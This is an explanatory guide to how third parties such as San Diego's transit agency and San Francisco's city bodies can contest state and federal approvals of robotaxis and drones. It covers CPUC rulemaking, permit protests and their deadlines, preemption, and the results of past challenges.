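# Contesting Approvals of Autonomous Vehicles and Drones: What Cities, Agencies and Residents Can Do

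## Who approves autonomous systems and what outsiders can do about it

A company that wants to run driverless taxis, self-driving trucks or delivery drones in the United States usually needs permission from a state or federal agency, and often from more than one. Affected cities, transit agencies, unions and residents are third parties, meaning they neither apply for the permission nor decide on it, but the law gives them ways to object before and after the decision. These ways differ greatly in who can use them, how quickly they must act, and what the regulator must do in response.

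San Diego's transit agency had no vote on Waymo's expansion into the city. The Metropolitan Transit System (MTS) runs the region's public transit and, as 10News noted, administers for-hire vehicles for ten cities, so it had about as good a claim to a say as any local body could have. In early November 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced that it would start service there in 2026. The MTS taxi committee recommended a challenge two weeks after the announcement, Times of San Diego (2025) reported. Two days later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the expansion. On January 15, 2026, eight weeks after that approval, the MTS board resolved by 12 votes to 1 to oppose driverless services without local oversight and to file protests with the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), according to Times of San Diego (2026).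 The CPUC received the protest in time, but its staff ruled the arguments out of scope and approved the expansion in August.

### Who decides what

California splits approval between two agencies. The DMV, acting under section 38750 of the state Vehicle Code, decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The manufacturer applies for a permit and describes its operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds, hours and weather in which the vehicle will drive itself. If the DMV finds no unreasonable risk of death or injury, it issues the permit. A manufacturer that wants to add a city must apply to amend its permit.

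The CPUC's review comes second and is narrower. The agency has long licensed companies that carry passengers for pay, and it treats robotaxi companies as part of that group. Its 2020 order on paid robotaxi service, the Deployment Decision, requires a company to submit a passenger safety plan that explains, for example, how riders will find the right car and reach a human during the trip. The commissioners vote on a company's first driverless permit. Staff normally decide on later changes, including new cities, and check only whether the updated plan meets the 2020 requirements.

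So a third party has to work out which agency handles its complaint. In the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff assigned safe operation on the road to the DMV, including whether a stalled robotaxi might block a trolley line, even though the CPUC licenses the taxi service. San Francisco's record suggests where outsiders can intervene. The city's transport agency, the SFMTA, lists 32 filings on autonomous vehicles by city bodies between May 2018 and February 2026, of which 27 went to the CPUC and three to the DMV. All three DMV filings concerned draft regulations rather than any one company's permit.

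Driverless trucks need the DMV's permission too. In 2026 the DMV lifted its ban on autonomous vehicles over 10,001 pounds and set testing requirements of up to 500,000 miles, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. But freight trucks carry no paying passengers, so they don't need a passenger license from the CPUC, and there is no obvious equivalent to the protest MTS filed.

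At the federal level, two agencies regulate these systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for the vehicle itself. It does not license taxi services or approve each model before sale; manufacturers certify their own compliance. Companies mainly need its permission for an exemption, typically for a vehicle without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. San Francisco's two filings with NHTSA both concerned such an exemption for the Origin, a vehicle from General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise. A bill before Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would set federal standards for autonomous vehicles and strengthen NHTSA's authority, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls the airspace and decides whether a company may fly delivery drones in it.

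### Why a city usually cannot refuse

The obstacle is preemption, the rule that state or federal law displaces local law on the same subject. California's constitution bars city ordinances that conflict with state law. Section 21 of the Vehicle Code makes that code uniform across the state and bars local ordinances on the matters it covers, unless the code permits them. Article XII, section 8, of the constitution separately bars cities from regulating anything that the legislature has placed under the CPUC. A San Diego ordinance against robotaxis would probably fail on all three grounds.

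Federal law also limits what states and cities can regulate. Where NHTSA has a safety standard, a state or city may not impose a different one on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. The leading drone example is Newton, Massachusetts, which tried to ban flights below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission. A federal court struck down that rule in 2017.

The practical argument for keeping cities out is that a single robotaxi trip can cross several city limits. Waymo told the CPUC in February 2026 that the commission had already refused cities a veto because it would produce a patchwork of local rules. Those who want cities involved argue from fairness as much as safety. Sean Elo-Rivera, the San Diego councilmember who chairs the taxi committee, complained that local drivers "jump through endless hoops" while a company like Waymo gets "a 20-day desk review."

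Cities that cannot regulate driverless vehicles tend to lobby instead. San Diego's council voted unanimously in September 2026 to urge the state to let cities decide (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026), and local transportation officials repeated the call in November (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026). San Francisco's mayor, generally friendly to the industry, called on regulators to adapt after more than 30 Waymos got stuck in a parking area at the July 4 fireworks (KQED). These appeals do not open a proceeding or oblige anyone to respond.

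Preemption leaves local bodies their rights as property owners. An airport can refuse to allow robotaxis on its property, and the CPUC's rules require a company to get the airport's permission before operating there. Airports kept this power in the latest round of changes. *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reported that the CPUC voted 5–0 in favor of airport service, with each airport still free to refuse.

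### Rulemaking and adjudication, parties and commenters

Agencies make two kinds of decision, and an argument that is good in one can carry no weight in the other. In a rulemaking, the agency sets rules for a whole industry, while in an adjudication it applies existing rules to one company, permit or complaint. Administrative lawyers use "adjudication" broadly, to include routine permits that staff approve without a hearing as well as hearings with witnesses.

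The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) opened a rulemaking on robotaxis, R.25-08-013, in August 2025. Questions about whether cities should have a veto, or whether robotaxis compete unfairly with taxis, belong in that proceeding. Waymo's request to serve San Diego was an adjudication, in which the CPUC does not accept policy objections to a request that follows existing rules. A protester there has to argue that the company broke the rules or left something out of its request. CPUC staff told San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System to take its policy case to the rulemaking.

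This creates a timing problem that legal skill can't fix. People tend to notice a technology when it is about to reach their own streets. That is the adjudication stage, and by then the general rules may be years old. San Francisco, where companies tested early, filed comments on the CPUC's pilot rules in 2018, but San Diego's fight began in November 2025, five years after the Deployment Decision.

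A participant's rights in a rulemaking also depend on their status. At the CPUC, a party can file briefs, comment on the draft decision and ask for a rehearing, while a commenter can only put views on the record. The commission decides who the parties are early in the case. In the current case, it did so around a January 9, 2026 prehearing conference, which the CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Setting Prehearing Conference* (2025) set to determine the parties, scope and schedule.

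The draft decision that commissioner Matthew Baker issued in September 2026 treated parties and members of the public differently. On each issue, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) set out what the parties wanted, by name and with page references, and then gave the commission's reasoning. The parties included Waymo, Tesla, the San Francisco and Los Angeles transport agencies, airports, union locals and a taxi workers' group. Three members of the public also wrote in. CPUC rules require the final decision to summarize such comments, and Baker summarized theirs in two sentences.

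Someone who protests a permit has a status between that of a party and a commenter. Anyone may file a protest, and once staff decide, the protester can ask the commissioners to review the decision. Several protesters did so in 2024, and the commissioners upheld the staff. Federal rulemaking mostly doesn't distinguish between these roles. Everyone who writes to NHTSA about a proposed rule is a commenter. The agency must respond to significant points, and a commenter who can show personal harm may later sue.

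### The available routes

The table covers the main ways in. The CPUC's deadlines are the firmest, and other agencies' vary.

| Route | Who may use it | Usual deadline | Strongest available result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking | Anyone as a commenter; those who ask early and show an interest as parties | For parties, the prehearing conference or the date in the opening order; for public comments, the close of the record | A rule that binds every company |
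| Permit protest (CPUC) | Any person or organization | 20 days from the company's filing; staff may allow less time on a supplement | Rejection of the request |
| Federal comment (NHTSA, FAA) | Anyone | The date in the agency's notice, often 30 to 60 days away | Denial of an exemption or approval, or conditions on it |
| Rehearing and court | Generally those who took part earlier; a court also demands standing, a showing of personal harm | At the CPUC, 30 days to seek rehearing, then 30 days from a denial to go to court | A court sets the approval aside |
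| Complaint after approval | Anyone | Usually none for an informal complaint | Suspension or narrowing of the permit |
| Statutory consent | Only a body that the law or the agency's rules name, such as an airport | Before service starts | A veto |

Someone who skips an early route may lose a later one. San Francisco contested Waymo's first driverless permit at nearly every stage. City agencies protested in January 2023 and commented on the draft approval in May. The commissioners approved the permit on August 10. A week later the city asked for a stay, and on September 11 it applied for a rehearing. In that application, the SFMTA and two other city bodies objected to the informal advice letter process, the short-form procedure the CPUC uses for these requests, and to the permit's lack of limits on area, hours or fleet size. The approval stood, and Baker wrote in 2026 that it had withstood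 legal challenge.

### Grading the result

A challenge can end in any of five ways, from most to least effect on the deployment:

- Refused or narrowed: the DMV barred Waymo from California freeways from November 11, 2026.
- Conditions added: Baker's draft would make a driverless pilot service file an airport's written consent before it serves that airport, as San Francisco's airport and the California Airports Council had asked.
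- Delayed: in February 2024 the CPUC suspended Waymo's request to expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula after five protests.
- Information released: the same Baker draft would publish service maps, hours and speed ranges for two more permit programs, over the objections of Waymo, Zoox, Tesla and Volkswagen.
- Answered only: CPUC staff summarized the MTS protest and approved Waymo's expansion as requested.

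The examples illustrate each grade, but not all of them resulted from protests. The freeway ban is by far the largest change, and Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, attributed it to robotaxis that kept entering active construction zones and to one that tried to pass police officers as they slowed traffic. The airport condition was part of a loosening of earlier rules, which had barred driverless pilot services from airports. Delay can hurt a company more than its place on the scale suggests. While the CPUC considered the 2026 expansion, Waymo could neither enter the new areas nor charge fares in its new Ojai vehicle, as Ars Technica (2026) reported.

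### Why influence is hard to prove

The 2024 suspension followed the protests by less than two weeks, and there are several accounts of why it happened. The official reason, quoted by ABC7 News, was only that the request "requires further staff review." KTVU's *Waymo expansion request suspended in San Mateo and Los Angeles counties* linked it to local leaders' concerns and to the injury of a cyclist in San Francisco. A CPUC spokesperson said that staff needed time to go through 81 responses and five protests, according to Blalock (2024), in *Waymo Can Now Expand to Los Angeles and San Francisco Peninsula*. The CPUC states on its status page that it commonly suspends such requests for additional review. The protests probably contributed to the suspension, at least by adding to what staff had to read.

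Review times also give no support to the idea that more protests mean a longer wait, though three cases can't establish much. The CPUC (2024) approved that request, which drew five protests, 42 days after Waymo filed it. The next request drew no protests and 23 letters of support, and the CPUC (2025) took 54 days. The San Diego request drew two protests and took 198 days, much longer than a 20-day desk review.

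It is unclear from the San Diego file whether MTS influenced the CPUC's questions to Waymo. MTS had cited a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco as a sign of what stalled robotaxis could do to its buses and trolleys. In May 2026, CPUC staff asked Waymo to explain how it protects riders during operational disruptions. Staff did not link this request to MTS, and in January the commission had already asked the parties in its rulemaking about the same outage, so staff may well have asked anyway.

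Judging outsiders' influence only by formal protests can also understate it, because companies talk to cities before they file and may change a request to avoid a fight. In its reply on the 2026 expansion, Waymo pointed out that no other local agency in the new territory had objected. The others may have been content, won what they wanted in private, or not known about the 20-day window. If a company drops a neighborhood from its map after a call from the city's transportation department, the regulator never sees the larger map and there is no protest to evaluate, even though the city may have gained more than any protester did.

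## Joining the rulemaking that sets the permit terms

San Diego's transit agency lost its challenge largely because the 2020 Deployment Decision had already "established the criteria and requirements" for charging robotaxi fares (CPUC, 2026), and staff do not add new ones when they review a permit request.

Section 1709 of the state Public Utilities Code also makes the commission's final orders conclusive in collateral proceedings, so a challenger can't undo an order in a later case about something else. A city that wants robotaxi permits to cap fleet size or require its approval therefore has to ask while the commission is writing the terms.

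### How the commission set the terms in 2020

The robotaxi rules grew out of R.12-12-011, a case about Uber and Lyft that the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) opened in December 2012. Its title mentioned passenger carriers, ridesharing and "new online-enabled transportation services," so a city planner skimming the CPUC's docket list would have had little reason to think of driverless cars.

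In May 2018 the commission used the case to create two pilot programs, one for robotaxis with a safety driver and one for robotaxis without. Companies in the driverless pilot had to keep a communication link open between passengers and remote operators throughout the ride, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CPUC Approves Full Use of Driverless Robocabs in San Francisco*. On November 19, 2020, the commissioners added two deployment programs, again one with a driver and one without, and let participating companies charge fares. Waymo's service runs under the driverless deployment program, so that program's terms applied in San Diego.

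Those terms give cities no veto. Waymo said the commission's reason was to avoid a patchwork of local rules. A veto would also have given back to cities some of the power that the state constitution denies them.

Airports did better, because the 2020 decision made their consent a condition of service. CleanTechnica's *Robotaxis Can Now Collect Cash Money From Passengers In California* (2020) quotes the passage at length. The CPUC's general rules for charter carriers already required an airport's permission, so the condition added less than it seems to. San Francisco's airport also raised concerns about terrorism and about whether a robotaxi could understand hand signals. The commission called these "serious, but the DMV should address those issues" in its own permitting. Almost six years later, CPUC staff relied on the same division of responsibility to set aside San Diego's concern about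 blocked trolley lines.

Streetsblog California's op-ed on the vote, *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* (2020), carries a note that its author updated it for last-minute changes in the decision. The closing weeks of a rulemaking evidently matter, at least for those who know what is in the draft.

In *Application of San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, the city's transport agency (SFMTA) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), which plans and funds transport there, then asked the commission to rehear the case and hear oral argument. The commission responded in May 2021 with D.21-05-017, which modified the 2020 decision but left the deployment programs in place.

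The modification probably didn't give the city much. In its 2023 rehearing application, the city complained about the advice letter procedure and the lack of operating limits. Both complaints concerned features of the program that the 2020 decision had created, and the 2021 order had evidently fixed neither. On those two complaints, the result is "answered only" on the outcome scale. The city's failure to overturn the 2020 decision came up again when it challenged Waymo's permit in court.

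In its 2020 decision, the commission promised a later rulemaking to revise the rules in light of company data and changes at the DMV. It opened that rulemaking on August 28, 2025, almost five years later. By then it had approved driverless permits for Waymo and Cruise, and its staff had approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles. A promise to revisit the rules doesn't limit what companies do in the meantime, so a city that drops its demand for a condition in return for such a promise is making a poor trade.

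### The steps, and where an outsider can act

A rulemaking starts when the commissioners vote to adopt an order that describes the problem and invites comments. In the current case, R.25-08-013, the CPUC first circulated its *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules* as a proposed decision. The announcement (CPUC, 2025) listed topics including driver-assistance systems, partnerships between robotaxi companies and other licensed carriers, and privately owned autonomous vehicles. The commission closed the 2012 case the same day.

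**Becoming a party.** Under Rule 1.4 of the CPUC's Rules of Practice and Procedure, anyone who files comments in response to the order opening the rulemaking becomes a party. Someone who misses that chance can ask orally at the prehearing conference or file a written motion later, but must then disclose whom they represent, state the arguments they intend to make, and show that these bear on the issues already in the case. The judge can refuse the request or limit what the newcomer may do.

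Under Rule 1.18, any member of the public can comment without becoming a party, through a tab on the case's web page. Comments that arrive before the commission closes the record become part of it. The commission must summarize relevant comments but does not have to answer them. Commenting takes an evening at most, whereas a party should expect to read and reply to filings for a year or longer.

Administrative law judge Robert Mason held the prehearing conference in January 2026, with Baker present (CPUC, *Reporter's Transcript*, 2026). Around that date, the judge also sent the parties written questions, which gave local agencies a chance to submit new evidence. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) discusses robotaxis that stalled during the December 2025 power outages.

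After the conference, the assigned commissioner issues a scoping memo that fixes the issues and the schedule. This may be the most important document in the case for an outsider, because a request that answers none of its questions falls outside the case. The current case divides its issues into tracks. The questions in the group now labeled Track 1A, which Baker reproduced, are mostly about administration. One is how to change the exemption process to "enhance Commission staff's flexibility and efficiency." Another is what more a pilot service should need at an airport "once the DMV and the relevant airport authority have provided permission." No question covers whether a city should have a say in where robotaxis run.

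**Opening and reply comments.** Parties file their positions, then respond to each other. The Track 1A record closed with the last replies on February 17, 2026. Most of the events that made robotaxis a public issue that year came later, including the stranded Waymos at San Francisco's July 4 fireworks, the approval of service in San Diego, the freeway ban, and the incident at a San Diego trolley station that Murga reported in November. Residents who wrote in after these events were too late for the Track 1A record.

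Baker issued his proposed decision on September 4, more than six months after the record closed. Rule 14.3 gives parties 20 days to comment and five more to reply, so opening comments were due around September 24. Comments have to identify factual, legal or technical errors in the draft, and the commission gives no weight to those that only repeat a position from earlier filings. A city that still wants local approval therefore has to show that the draft misstated the record or the law, which is much harder than asking for that approval in January.

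These deadlines can change, so anyone relying on one should check the current rules. In late 2025 the commission was revising its procedural rules through a draft resolution, ALJ-485, according to the law firm Stoel Rives (2025).

The commissioners can adopt, amend or reject the draft. They could take up Baker's draft no earlier than their October 8 meeting.

A city can also meet privately with commissioners during the rulemaking, as freely as Waymo can. The CPUC classes R.25-08-013 as quasi-legislative, and its rules for such cases neither restrict private contact with commissioners nor require anyone to report it. The drawback is that nobody reading the file afterwards can tell which meeting led to a change in the text.

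### What local bodies, airports and unions got

The table shows how far Baker's draft of September 2026 meets the requests. LADOT is the Los Angeles Department of Transportation, SFO is San Francisco's airport, and the SEIU locals are branches of the Service Employees International Union.

| Request | Who asked | What Baker proposed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public maps and operating limits in every program | LADOT, Santa Monica, SFMTA, SFCTA, SFO, California Airports Council, San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance | Extend them to the driverless pilot and to deployment with a driver | Information released |
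| Advance notice when an operating area changes | SFCTA | Company reports within one business day after the DMV approves the change | Information released, but only afterwards |
| Notice of such changes to airports | SFO, California Airports Council | No separate notice | Answered only |
| A new 30-day attestation for major changes to the operating area | LADOT, SFCTA | Refused | Answered only |
| CPUC review before a suspended permit resumes | LADOT, Santa Monica, SFMTA, SFCTA, SFO, SEIU locals, taxi workers | Adopted, with staff deciding | Conditions added |
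| Approval by state and local agencies before a suspended permit resumes | SEIU locals | Not adopted | Answered only |
| Staff to restore only pilot permits with a driver, and none after safety problems or deception | SFMTA, SFO | Not adopted; staff may restore any permit and refer hard cases to the commissioners | Answered only |
| Written airport consent, posted publicly | SFO, California Airports Council, SFMTA | Adopted | Conditions added; information released |
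| Data on airport trips or congestion | LADOT, SEIU locals, taxi workers | Not adopted | Answered only |
| A moratorium on commercial robotaxi service at airports | Taxi workers | Not adopted | Answered only |

Public maps are a less clear win than the opposition from the companies and a carmakers' association suggests. The DMV already posts approved locations, hours, weather conditions and speeds for companies with its driverless testing and deployment permits, so Baker mainly added the types of road and a second place to find the information. Tesla called the information a trade secret, while the companies argued that the DMV's postings made a CPUC requirement unnecessary. The requirement does not cover the drivered pilot, perhaps because the DMV lets companies test with a driver anywhere in the state and so has no map to post.

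It is also hard to say who won it, because seven parties and all three members of the public who commented asked for more openness. Baker noted that CPUC staff had also been getting requests for the same information from journalists, residents and local governments, none of whom needed to join the case to ask. Those repeated requests may have done as much as the filings.

A company entering the CPUC's programs has to attest that its fleet has already spent 30 days on California roads under its DMV permit. Waymo didn't have to do this again when it added Los Angeles. LADOT wanted a new attestation for certain changes, such as a new type of road like freeways. The SFCTA wanted one for any change that materially affected the passenger safety plan. Waymo replied that the rule exists to give a new fleet road experience before it carries passengers, and that an operating company already has that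 experience. Baker agreed, quoting the commission's 2018 reasoning.

That answers the general argument but doesn't really answer LADOT's. Experience on city streets isn't experience on freeways, and Baker didn't explain why the 2018 reasoning should apply equally to both. Two months later, the DMV banned Waymo from freeways. Thirty more days of driving might well not have exposed the construction-zone problem behind the ban. Still, the episode suggests that the distinction between kinds of road matters more than the draft allowed.

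The local bodies got part of what they wanted on suspended permits. When the DMV suspends a robotaxi company's permit, the company's CPUC authority lapses too, and the existing rules were unclear about what should happen when the DMV lifts the suspension. Zoox wanted CPUC authority to return automatically unless passenger safety had been at stake. Baker instead proposed that every company show staff that it has resolved the problem. The requests to keep deceptive companies off the road had a basis, since the DMV suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 partly for misrepresenting safety information, but Baker did not adopt such a bar.

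The SEIU locals made the most demanding request, that state and local agencies approve a company before it could resume operating. Baker recorded the request in one sentence of his draft, but he didn't address it in his discussion of the issue or give a reason for refusing it. The most likely reason is jurisdiction.

Baker's framing of the issue left out other comments. He wrote that parties had commented on a broad set of issues about vehicles built without steering wheels or pedals, but he addressed only passenger notice and consent. On that point he cited only Waymo, Zoox, Volkswagen and Tesla.

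### When staff decide instead of commissioners

The draft moves several decisions from the five commissioners to their staff. This may be the change that matters most to future objectors.

A company in a deployment program that wants an exemption from the CPUC's vehicle rules has needed a commission order, which requires a public agenda item and a vote. Baker proposed that staff approve or deny the kinds of exemption that companies have already received. An exemption would last as long as the company keeps its authorization and the facts stay materially the same, and annual renewal in the pilot programs would end.

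His reasons are sensible, if limited. Staff spend time rechecking routine technical requests, nobody has contested one, and no safety problem has turned up. Zoox, for example, needed an exemption from inspection rules because its vehicle has no windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer to inspect. A city seems to lose little when such requests stop going to a vote, and the draft makes most of these exemptions unnecessary.

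The argument's weak point is that it relies on nobody having objected. Few outsiders follow requests to use a parent company's vehicles, so the lack of objections may only mean that nobody was watching. Once the rule takes effect, anyone who starts watching will have fewer chances to object.

The same thing happens elsewhere in the draft, with more at stake:

- A driverless pilot service that wants to serve an airport would send its documents straight to staff. There would be no advice letter, and so no 20-day window for protests.
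- Staff "shall issue" approval once the documents are complete. A third party who thinks the safety plan is bad, as opposed to missing, has no obvious way in.
- Staff could restore a suspended permit on the company's showing that it had fixed the problem. A public filing would follow only if the fix materially changed a driverless deployment company's passenger safety plan.
- Staff could publish and revise a guidebook on what companies should submit. It would not be binding, but companies would presumably follow it, and the draft provides for no comment on it.

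The protest route would mostly remain available for Waymo's driverless deployment permit. Adding a city or a new vehicle model would still require a Tier 2 advice letter, and staff may send a reinstatement to the commissioners if it raises a novel policy question or an unresolved factual dispute. The change would mainly hurt people who want to object while a service is still a pilot, which is arguably when objections are easiest to accommodate.

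San Francisco got a public vote on Waymo's first driverless permit in 2023, which it lost. The 2020 decision left expansions to staff, so San Diego got a letter in 2026 instead of a vote. An outsider reading a proposed decision should probably look for the words "staff may" before anything about safety.

### The October rally and the December vote

The October 8 date passed without a vote. On October 29, Uber and Lyft drivers, public employees and local officials rallied outside the CPUC's meeting in San Francisco to call for local governments to have more say over robotaxis in their cities, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. Labor leaders and officials promised to keep up the pressure. The commission was still adopting the rules at that point.

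When the demand was made, the record had been closed for eight months, the comment period on the draft had ended, and the scoping questions for this track had never included local control. The CPUC's rules did not require anyone to answer the demand. Commissioners can respond to political pressure at any stage, though, and the rally may have been aimed as much at legislators as at them.

The commissioners adopted the new rules on December 3, according to 驾驶美学 (2026), in *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？*, a Chinese-language guide for airport passengers. The commission also dropped its own approval step for airport rides, as Hale reported. Baker's September proposal would have made driverless services wait for a written notice from staff. A company with the right permit still needs the airport's consent and has to notify the CPUC by email, according to another Chinese-language article, 洗车日 (2026), *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？*.

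Both Chinese articles are labeled as AI-generated from public information, so the date and the email procedure are worth checking against the order itself. The articles agree with Hale on the main point. If they are right, the text changed in the companies' favor in its last three months. Zoox in particular had argued that ordinary charter and ride-hail firms face no such paperwork at airports.

None of these accounts mentions a new role for cities. They cover airports, not maps, attestations or suspended permits, so the grades for those rows are based on Baker's draft. The delay from October to December can't be credited to the rally either, because the rally took place three weeks after the first possible voting date.

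### Getting back in after the vote

A third party who missed the rulemaking has two ways to ask for a change in the rules themselves, and both are uphill.

Rule 16.4 allows a petition to modify an existing decision. The petitioner should file within a year of the decision taking effect or explain the delay. Someone who was not a party must also explain how the decision affects them and why they did not take part earlier. San Diego's transit agency could fairly say that no company had announced robotaxis there in 2020. But the petition would go to the commission that had just approved the updated rules 5–0.

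The alternative is a petition under section 1708.5 of the Public Utilities Code, which lets any interested person ask the commission to adopt, amend or repeal a regulation. The commission has six months to deny the petition or open a proceeding, but under its Rule 6.3 it will not take up an issue it has acted on in the previous 12 months.

Joining R.25-08-013 now is probably the better option. Baker's draft left the case open, with a decision still to come on children riding alone, and the commission's 2025 announcement covered subjects well beyond Track 1A. A newcomer needs to show that its arguments fit the issues already in the case, so a city seeking local control would have to try to get that question into the next scoping memo. It would need to ask before the commissioner writes the memo, and it is unlikely to receive public notice of when that will happen.

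## Protesting an individual permit

A transit agency or resident who missed the rulemaking can still object when a company asks to serve their area. A protest takes little more than writing a letter, and staff who approve the request anyway have to explain why they rejected the protest. However, the CPUC has approved all six requests to start or expand paid driverless service that it had received by February 2026, including five that drew protests.

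### How a request moves through the CPUC

The procedure comes from the CPUC's *General Order 96-B*, which the commission wrote for gas, electric, telephone and water companies that want to change their rates or terms of service. In 2020 the commission modeled its robotaxi process on that order.

The general order sorts advice letters into three tiers. A Tier 1 letter can take effect while staff are still reviewing it, a Tier 2 letter needs staff approval, and a Tier 3 letter needs a vote of the commissioners. A robotaxi company's first driverless deployment permit requires a Tier 3 letter, and its later expansions require Tier 2 letters.

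The company emails its letter to the CPUC's service lists, the mailing lists for particular cases. Waymo sent its 2026 request to the lists for the current rulemaking and three older cases, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026). The protest period starts when the company files, so a city that wants the full period should join those lists well in advance.

Protests are due within 20 days. A protest must identify the letter, state its grounds, and give supporting facts or legal argument. The protester must also send it to the company the same day. Staff may choose to accept a late protest. They can also extend the deadline, as they did in January 2023, giving San Francisco 42 days to protest Waymo's first request.

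The company then has five business days to reply, and the protester is not allowed to respond to that reply. The original protest therefore has to include anything that might rebut the company's likely defense.

Staff have 30 days from filing to decide. If they need longer, they suspend the letter for up to 120 more days, or longer if the company agrees in writing. They may ask the company for more information. If material factual issues remain after that, they must reject the letter, and the company can start again with a formal application. The rejection rule is probably the most useful one for a protester with good evidence, but no robotaxi request has yet failed because of it.

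Staff can approve a request over a protest if the protest lacks proper grounds, is clearly wrong, or raises an issue they can reject on a technical basis. Under Rule 7.6.3, the protester has 10 days to ask the commissioners to review the approval, which takes effect in the meantime.

### The six permitted grounds

Rule 7.4.2 lists six grounds for a protest, and outsiders have made arguments close to each of them. The table draws on *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), which San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) filed with two other city bodies, and on the CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* (2024), which responded to the protests against Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles.

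| Ground | Closest argument so far | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not give proper notice | Taxi workers, 2024: Waymo left out the required cover sheet | The letter contained the same information, and the omission hampered nobody |
| The request violates a statute or commission order, or lacks authority under one | San Francisco's county transportation authority, 2024: the CPUC had to review environmental effects and public safety | State law did not require environmental review, and the request followed the 2020 decision |
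| The letter contains material errors or omissions | Taxi workers, 2024: the safety plan covered emergency responders inadequately | The 2020 decision does not require the plan to cover them |
| The same request is pending in a formal CPUC case | Los Angeles and San Mateo County, 2024: lawsuits over Waymo's first permit were pending | The lawsuits were in court, and no court had issued a stay |
| The request needs a hearing, or does not suit the advice letter process | San Francisco, 2023; Los Angeles and San Mateo County, 2024 | The 2020 decision prescribed advice letters, and nobody identified a disputed fact about the safety plan |
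| The request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory | San Francisco, 2023: an unlimited fleet at all hours; taxi workers, 2024: "numerous incidents" since 2020 | The CPUC classed these as objections to its policy |

Two limits weaken protests the most. Protesters cannot object on policy grounds to a request that follows existing rules, and they cannot call a request unreasonable if agreeing with them would mean reopening an earlier order.

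The general order uses utility rates to illustrate the bar on policy objections. If the commission has set a price band, anyone can protest a price outside the band, but nobody can protest a price inside it as unfair. The 2020 Deployment Decision set no cap on fleet size and no limits on hours beyond those in the company's DMV permit, so in effect the band is very wide and nearly everything a city would call unreasonable falls inside it.

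Rule 5.1 seems to offer a way around this, because it describes advice letters as suitable for requests that are unlikely to be controversial or to raise important policy questions. Los Angeles argued in 2024 that robotaxis are controversial and raise such questions. The CPUC replied in its *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024) that the 2020 decision had authorized the use of advice letters for driverless service. The rule's text supports the CPUC, since it separately allows an advice letter wherever a commission order authorizes one. But on this reading, a request can get the quick review no matter how controversial it is.

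### Six requests, six approvals

The table covers every driverless deployment letter on the CPUC's status page as of February 2026, updated with the August approval.

| Request | Filed | Protests | Approved | Days | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise 1: first permit | Nov. 5, 2021 | Yes | June 2, 2022 | 209 | Commissioners |
| Waymo 1: first permit | Dec. 12, 2022 | Yes | Aug. 10, 2023 | 241 | Commissioners, 3–1 |
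| Cruise 2: expansion in San Francisco | Dec. 16, 2022 | Yes | Aug. 10, 2023 | 237 | Commissioners, 3–1; later stayed |
| Waymo 2: Los Angeles and the Peninsula | Jan. 19, 2024 | Five | Mar. 1, 2024 | 42 | Staff; commissioners affirmed |
| Waymo 3: more of the Peninsula and San José | Mar. 26, 2025 | None | May 19, 2025 | 54 | Staff |
| Waymo 4: 18 counties and the Ojai vehicle | Jan. 28, 2026 | Two | Aug. 14, 2026 | 198 | Staff |

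Every request that went to a vote took more than 200 days, and every request that staff decided took less, partly because a vote requires a draft resolution and at least 30 days of public review. For a protester who mainly wants delay, who decides the request therefore matters more than how many others protest.

When a decision on a Tier 2 letter takes more than a technical check, the rules send it from staff to the commissioners. The commissioners voted on Cruise's second request, which was a Tier 2 expansion. In 2024 the taxi workers argued that deciding whether a safety plan protects emergency responders also requires judgment. The commissioners disagreed, saying staff only had to compare the plan with the list of topics in the 2020 decision.

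#### San Francisco, August 2023

San Francisco protested Waymo's first permit after the company asked to charge for rides on nearly every street in the city, at any hour, with no limit on fleet size. The city did not oppose paid service, and it praised several of Waymo's features. It asked the CPUC to keep robotaxis out of the downtown core and off the streets at peak hours until a company had run for several months without significant disruption. It also proposed a fleet cap that would rise in steps, such as 100, 200 and 400 cars.

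The city called the request unreasonable. As a fallback, it argued that an advice letter was the wrong place to resolve the problem of robotaxis blocking traffic, because the problem had arisen after the 2020 decision. The city needed this argument because the CPUC could otherwise dismiss the limits as new policy.

The city's evidence against Waymo was thin at that point, as most reported incidents involved Cruise. SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (2023), filed on May 31, reported 34 Waymo incidents in March and 30 in April, up from five in January. It attached firefighters' written reports of 18 incidents, some involving Waymo and others Cruise. It also described a Waymo car that drove into a construction site and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working. The counts showed that the problem was no longer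 only Cruise's, but they can't show whether Waymo's cars were getting worse, because they depended on what people happened to report and Waymo was driving more by then.

The commission decided that San Francisco had not stated proper grounds and treated its protest as a "response." The general order defines a response as a document that unconditionally supports the request, but the city's protest did not.

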